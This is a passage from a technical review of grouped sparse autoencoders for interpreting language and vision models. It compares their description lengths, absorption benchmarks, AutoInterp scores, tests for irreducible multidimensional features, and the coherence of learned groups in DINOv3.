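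$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{K}{s} + L_\delta(a) + L_\delta(x-\hat{x}) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D)$$

In the terms for the coefficients and the remaining error, a number with variance $\sigma^2$ takes $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, or none if its variance is below $\delta$. A coefficient with variance $16\delta$ takes 2 bits, and one with variance $4\delta$ takes 1 bit. The last term is the number of bits for the dictionary divided by the $N$ tokens that use it. With SASA's GPT-2 settings and 300 million tokens, this is less than one bit per token, so extra columns add very few bits on this scale, apart from those for the longer names.

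Fel and colleagues chose $\delta$ by testing how much error they could add to DINOv3's activations before accuracy on vision tasks fell. They rounded the activations more and more coarsely and gave them to simple classifiers trained on the originals. Accuracy on image classification and segmentation hardly fell until the rounded activations explained only 80% of the original variance. For depth estimation, the rounded activations had to explain 90% of the variance to keep 95% of the accuracy. The main analysis therefore allows an error of 20% of the variance, and further runs allow 10%, 5% and 1%.

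At the 20% error level, groups in the Grassmannian design described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than single directions did, for every dictionary size and every number of active groups. Fel and colleagues also report an advantage for the other two designs and the other error levels, but the best width in the Vanilla design was sometimes one, so wider groups did not always save bits. The Group Lasso design saved the most bits on identifying the active groups but left more error to transmit.

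The sweep also never activates more than 64 units, so a code of single directions has at most 64 coefficients, while a code of groups can have up to 384. An ordinary SAE with 100 or 200 active latents might have a shorter description than any of the single-direction codes in the sweep.

This result is for images. Dalili and Mahdavi, *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, and Muchane and colleagues don't report description lengths for their language-model autoencoders. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey used the same principle to evaluate ordinary SAEs in 2024. An error of 20% would also be far too high for a language model, judging by the ReLU SAE on Mistral, which lost 5.9 points of CE score with only 3.3% of the variance unexplained.

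The GPT-2 results allow a rough estimate. The table lists several codes from the 12,288-column runs and the number of bits needed to specify which units are active in each.

| Code | Active units | Bits for names | Coefficients | CE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA, width 6 | 20 of 2,048 | 159 | 120 | 98.5% |
| SASA, width 4 | 30 of 3,072 | 240 | 120 | 98.8% |
| TopK SAE | 30 of 12,288 | 300 | 30 | 98.7% |
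| TopK SAE | 60 of 12,288 | 543 | 60 | 99.2% |
| TopK SAE | 120 of 12,288 | 969 | 120 | 99.5% |

The TopK SAE with 30 active latents reconstructs slightly better than SASA at width six. It uses 141 more bits to identify the active latents but has 90 fewer coefficients, so its total code is shorter if coefficients average more than about 1.6 bits each. Under the rule above, a coefficient takes 1.6 bits when its standard deviation is about three times the allowed error. Groups of width four score almost the same as the TopK SAE, and the TopK code is shorter than theirs if coefficients average more than 0.7 bits.

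Accurate reconstruction probably needs more bits than that for most coefficients, in which case single latents would give the shorter description of GPT-2's activations. This estimate could be too favourable or too unfavourable to SASA, because many coefficients inside a group may be weak and need almost no bits, and because equal CE scores don't guarantee that the two codes leave the same amount of error to transmit.

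## Are the groups easier to interpret, and do they find real multidimensional features?

A code that reconstructs activations less accurately may still be useful if its parts are easier to interpret. Dalili and Mahdavi compared groups with ordinary latents beyond a few word families, using two standard SAE tests. The first measures absorption using the first letters of words, and the second measures how well a written description predicts when a unit is active. SASA mostly outperformed the ordinary SAEs on the first test but did worse than them on the second.

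### Absorption of first letters

Suppose one latent is active on words that begin with S and another only on the word "snake". The "snake" latent's direction can include the S direction, so the S latent can stay inactive on that word, which saves one active latent. Someone who labelled the S latent "begins with S" would then wrongly conclude that "snake" doesn't begin with S. First letters make a good test because we know every word's first letter.

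Dalili and Mahdavi adapted their family test from this benchmark, which David Chanin and colleagues designed, so the two work in much the same way. Here the probe uses the model's activations on words in prompts such as "snake has the first letter:" to find the direction that marks words beginning with a given letter. The table gives GPT-2 results for dictionaries with 24,576 columns.

| | 60 active scalars | 120 | 240 |
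|---|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, SASA | 16.3% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Full absorption, best SAE | 14.8% | 21.4% | 17.8% |
| Mean absorption, SASA | 10.7% | 11.3% | 21.5% |
| Mean absorption, best SAE | 9.1% | 21.7% | 23.1% |

Dalili and Mahdavi also tried dictionaries half and twice the size, for nine settings in all. SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight of them but the lowest mean absorption in only four.

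On Mistral 7B, SASA had 4.4% full absorption and 25.9% mean absorption, compared with 17.0% and 66.1% for the published ReLU SAE. The ReLU SAE keeps more than three times as many scalars active, and absorption often rises with the number of active latents. On GPT-2, for example, the BatchTopK SAE's mean absorption rose from 9.1% with 60 active latents to 32.4% with 240. Part of SASA's improvement on Mistral may therefore come from having fewer active scalars.

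The improvement doesn't seem to come from wide groups. In dictionaries with 12,288 columns and 120 active scalars, full absorption was 14.5% for the best ordinary SAE, 9.7% for groups of six and 5.9% for pairs. Pairs also had less full absorption than groups of six at two of the other three budgets. That makes sense if a first letter needs only one direction, but it doesn't explain why grouping helps at all.

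### Scoring groups or single coordinates

In the first-letter test, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each of SASA's coordinates as if it were a separate latent, which affects the two scores in opposite ways.

The rule for counting full absorption probably makes it look lower in the group SAE. A word counts as fully absorbed only if all the main latents are below $10^{-8}$. A TopK SAE sets every latent outside the top 120 to exactly zero, but an open group passes on all six of its coefficients, however small. Suppose the main coordinate for S has a value of 0.01 on "snake" and another group supplies nearly all of the S direction. If the rule ignores signs, the word doesn't count as fully absorbed, even though the main coordinate is useless there.

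Mean absorption can be higher because the basis inside a group is arbitrary. Suppose an activation has length 10 along the S direction, and one group of width two supplies all of it. If the first coordinate points along the S direction, it supplies all 10 and nothing is absorbed. If we rotate the basis by 45°, each coordinate supplies 5. Both are active on the same tokens, so adding the second to the main latents may not raise the F1 score enough for the benchmark to include it. The benchmark would then count half of the S component as absorbed, although the group's reconstruction and gating are unchanged.

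These two effects would explain why SASA's lead is more consistent on full absorption than on mean absorption, but no one has tested this by rescoring the same autoencoder both ways.

In the family test, Dalili and Mahdavi scored whole groups, so the result doesn't depend on the basis. But this compares SASA units that have six directions each with SAE units that have one, and a unit with more directions can cover more of a family before anything counts as absorbed. Combining the ordinary SAE's latents into sets of six would make the comparison more even.

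### Written descriptions

The second test, AutoInterp, comes from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. A language model reads passages that activate a unit, describes what they have in common, and uses that description to predict which new passages will activate the unit. Dalili and Mahdavi sampled 1,000 units from each autoencoder, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and measured a group's activity by the length of its contribution.

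The predictions were right 83.2% of the time for SASA, 86.3% for the TopK SAE, 87.7% for BatchTopK and 88.4% for Matryoshka. Scores varied by at most half a point between repeated evaluations, so noise does not explain SASA's lower score.

Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group may combine several related feature values, which makes its activity harder to capture in a single description. The tokens that activate a group may be more varied than those that activate a single latent. They are not more frequent on average, since with 20 of 4,096 groups or 120 of 24,576 latents active per token, the average group or latent is active on about one token in 205. "Words about time" would describe the calendar group in GPT-2 quite well, but a group that responded to months and to something unrelated would need a two-part description.

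A low score could therefore mean that a group represents one rich concept or mixes several. The test also uses only the length of a group's contribution, which shows when the group is active but not what the contribution's position in the subspace means. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace doesn't provide interpretable coordinates within it, and that they often had to inspect groups by hand.

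### Several features in one group

Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann trained groups of two latents on GPT-2, but Engels was unsure whether the groups represented multidimensional features or only pairs of one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. In many groups, the two latents were active on nearly the same tokens and had related meanings. But plots of some groups' planes showed little multidimensional structure. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* acknowledges that clustering the latents of an ordinary SAE might have found the same examples.

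A gate that counts groups encourages this kind of mixing. Suppose a model has one feature for the past tense and another for verbs of speech, and both are active on "said". They take up two of the $s$ places if they are in separate groups but only one if they share a group, which leaves a place for another group. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, a single group also sometimes represented up to three straight-line features.

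Ordinary SAEs also mix correlated features when too few latents can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 are active at a time on average. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. An SAE with 5 blended features that tend to occur together, and this affected the latents for the most common features most. An SAE with 18 also mixed features.

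Mixing two features does less damage in a group than in a single latent. A latent that blends them has one direction, which matches neither feature, and its one coefficient can't separate them. A group that spans both directions can still reconstruct each feature, and a person who notices that there are two can separate them afterwards.

### Two tests for features that can't be broken up

Engels and colleagues turned their definition of a reducible feature into two scores that could detect such a mixture. Let $f$ be a point's position within the feature's subspace. The separability index looks for a rotation that splits $f$ into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that carry as little information about each other as possible:

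$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. A value near zero means that the feature consists of two independent ones. For example, latitude and longitude would be separate features if knowing a place's latitude revealed nothing about its longitude.

The mixture index looks for a direction $v$ and an offset $c$ such that as many points as possible fall into a narrow band:

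$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

If corgis lie along one axis and poodles along another, the poodle coordinate is zero for every corgi. When the two breeds are equally common, a narrow band around zero on the poodle axis contains half of the points. Engels and colleagues set $\epsilon$, which controls the width of the band, to 0.1. A high fraction of points in the band suggests that part of the data needs fewer dimensions than the whole feature has.

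The table gives both scores for four simple cases, calculated for ideal points without noise.

| Points in a plane | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent yes/no properties (four corners of a square) | 0 bits | 50% |
| Two breeds of dog, each on its own axis, with varying strength | 1 bit | 50% |
| Two on/off features, both present on half of the tokens and one alone on the rest | 0.12 bits | 75% |
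| Seven equally common weekdays, evenly spaced on a circle | 1.95 bits | 29% |

The third row is the case that worried Engels. Its separability index is low and its mixture index is high, and both indicate that the group should be broken up. The breeds are a mixture but not separable, which is why the definition needs both conditions. The weekdays score well on both indices because no band can hold more than two of the seven days.

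The tests can also give misleading results. If the four seasons are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle, they form a square, and a 45° rotation splits them into two independent yes/no properties. The test would then classify the seasons as reducible, although they form a cycle just as the weekdays do. A normally distributed cloud of points is always separable, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. If two correlated features produced the cloud, that rotation generally won't recover their directions.

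Engels and colleagues ran the tests on clusters of ordinary SAE latents, and the results depended on how they combined the scores. When they multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index, the clusters for weekdays, months and years ranked in the top 30 of 1,000. When they instead ranked each cluster by the better of its positions on the two scores, the months cluster dropped to 105th. They note that their definitions are statistical and don't involve interventions on the model.

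No published work seems to apply these tests to trained groups. The input is easy to get, since it is just one group's contributions on the tokens where it is active, but the search is harder. In a plane, Engels and colleagues could try 1,000 angles, but a rotation in six dimensions has 15 free angles. For larger clusters, they tested pairs of neighbouring principal components and averaged the results. The same shortcut would work for a group of width six, but it could miss a circle that doesn't line up with those components.

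### Further doubts and the replies so far

*Negative Results on Group SAEs* raises three further doubts about the whole approach. The first is that researchers have few known multidimensional features to check their results against, mainly the calendar circles. Synthetic data now provides many more, but only ones that researchers designed. In language models, the best substitute is to intervene on a group, as Dalili and Mahdavi did when they removed and added the calendar groups in Mistral 7B. This shows that the group affects the model's output, but a group of several one-dimensional features could pass the same test.

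Another check would be to compare the groups from different training runs. If correlated features ended up in the same group by accident, separate runs would probably group them differently. Jerpelea and Ananthram made this comparison for two runs on the same synthetic data with different random starting points. Most groups in one run had a counterpart in the other that was active on the same vectors, though the match was weaker for features that tend to split between two groups. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 with three seeds, so the same comparison would take little extra work there.

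The second doubt is that a model may contain more multidimensional structures than a dictionary has room for. Engels's example is token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. An SAE with one latent per token would reconstruct every embedding perfectly with one active latent. But the embeddings probably contain more structures than there are tokens, because each token can belong to several. "Monday" lies on the weekday circle and might also belong to structures for capitalised words or for words about work.

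None of the 2026 results answers this. Grouping arguably makes the problem worse, because each structure needs its own group. SASA's main dictionary for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups, while GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Engels suggested that we might instead need an approach based on circuits, the computations that connect features.

The third doubt concerns two strong alternatives, Matryoshka SAEs and clustering. In Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison, Matryoshka SAEs had the best description score and the lowest family absorption among the ordinary SAEs, but also the highest first-letter absorption, with 35.0% of cases fully absorbed. They did best on the quality measures in *SynthSAEBench*, even when the features were active less often, but all the features there are single directions. Matryoshka SAEs therefore remain a strong alternative for one-dimensional features, and SASA's advantage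 over them is clearest for families of words.

The best evidence that groups improve on clustering SAE latents comes from the Manifold Zoo, where groups recovered the planted features better than clusters did, especially when features were correlated. Jerpelea and Ananthram had also tried to recover multidimensional features from SAEs trained on vision models, using correlations and Ising couplings between latents, "but without great success". On language models, Dalili and Mahdavi compared their groups with single latents or, when predicting family members, with sets of up to 24 individually ranked latents. They didn't test whether clusters of latents from an equally good SAE would close the gap in absorption, so that question remains open for language models.

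### How coherent groups are in a vision model

The most direct evidence on whether groups mix unrelated content comes from images. Chang and Krutsylo trained groups on DINOv3 and took the six images that activated each group most strongly, with the relevant patches marked. They formed three pairs from them and asked whether the marked patches in each pair shared a specific meaning, such as an object, a part or a material. They also asked whether one theme fitted at least five of the six images. Three separate instances of GPT-6.1 Sol judged each case by majority vote, without knowing which method had produced it.

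| Method | Use of object labels | Pairs with a shared meaning | Groups with one theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla groups | none | 59.9% | 66.1% |
| Vanilla groups with object losses | in the loss | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| SLiCS, with a separate set of directions per category | in the loss | 83.4% | 97.1% |
| GGF | in the starting directions and the loss | 93.4% | 99.4% |

About a third of the groups trained without labels had no common theme. In one example, the marked patches of a Vanilla group shared no specific meaning in any of the three pairs, while a GGF group responded to baseball gloves in all six images. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave lower scores overall but also ranked GGF first. People didn't judge the groups, so the percentages depend on these models' criteria for a shared meaning.

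The small number of groups may also have lowered the scores. Chang and Krutsylo used only 75, to match the 75 object categories in their data, so each group had to cover a lot. Fel and colleagues used at least 4,096 groups on the same kind of model. Unsupervised groups could be more specific in a larger dictionary.

Adding losses based on object labels to an otherwise unchanged design raised the share of coherent pairs by 8 points. GGF also initializes each group with the directions along which the labelled patches of one category vary most, and adjusts the loss weights during training. Together, these two changes added another 25.5 points. All three versions have the same kind of groups and the same gate, so much of the mixing comes from the initialization and the losses.

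When Chang and Krutsylo withheld the labels of about half the categories, GGF's coherence fell to 79.9%, still well above the 60.4% for groups trained without labels. With 4,096 groups, training with labels lowered explained variance from 80.4% to 76.9%. But the single best group for a category reconstructed 42.8% of the difference between an object and its surroundings, up from 21.4%.

A coherent group can still hold several one-dimensional features. A group for birds might have separate directions for feathers, beaks and wings, and every image would fit the theme "bird". Chang and Krutsylo treat objects as stand-ins for concepts and don't claim that each object is one feature of the model.
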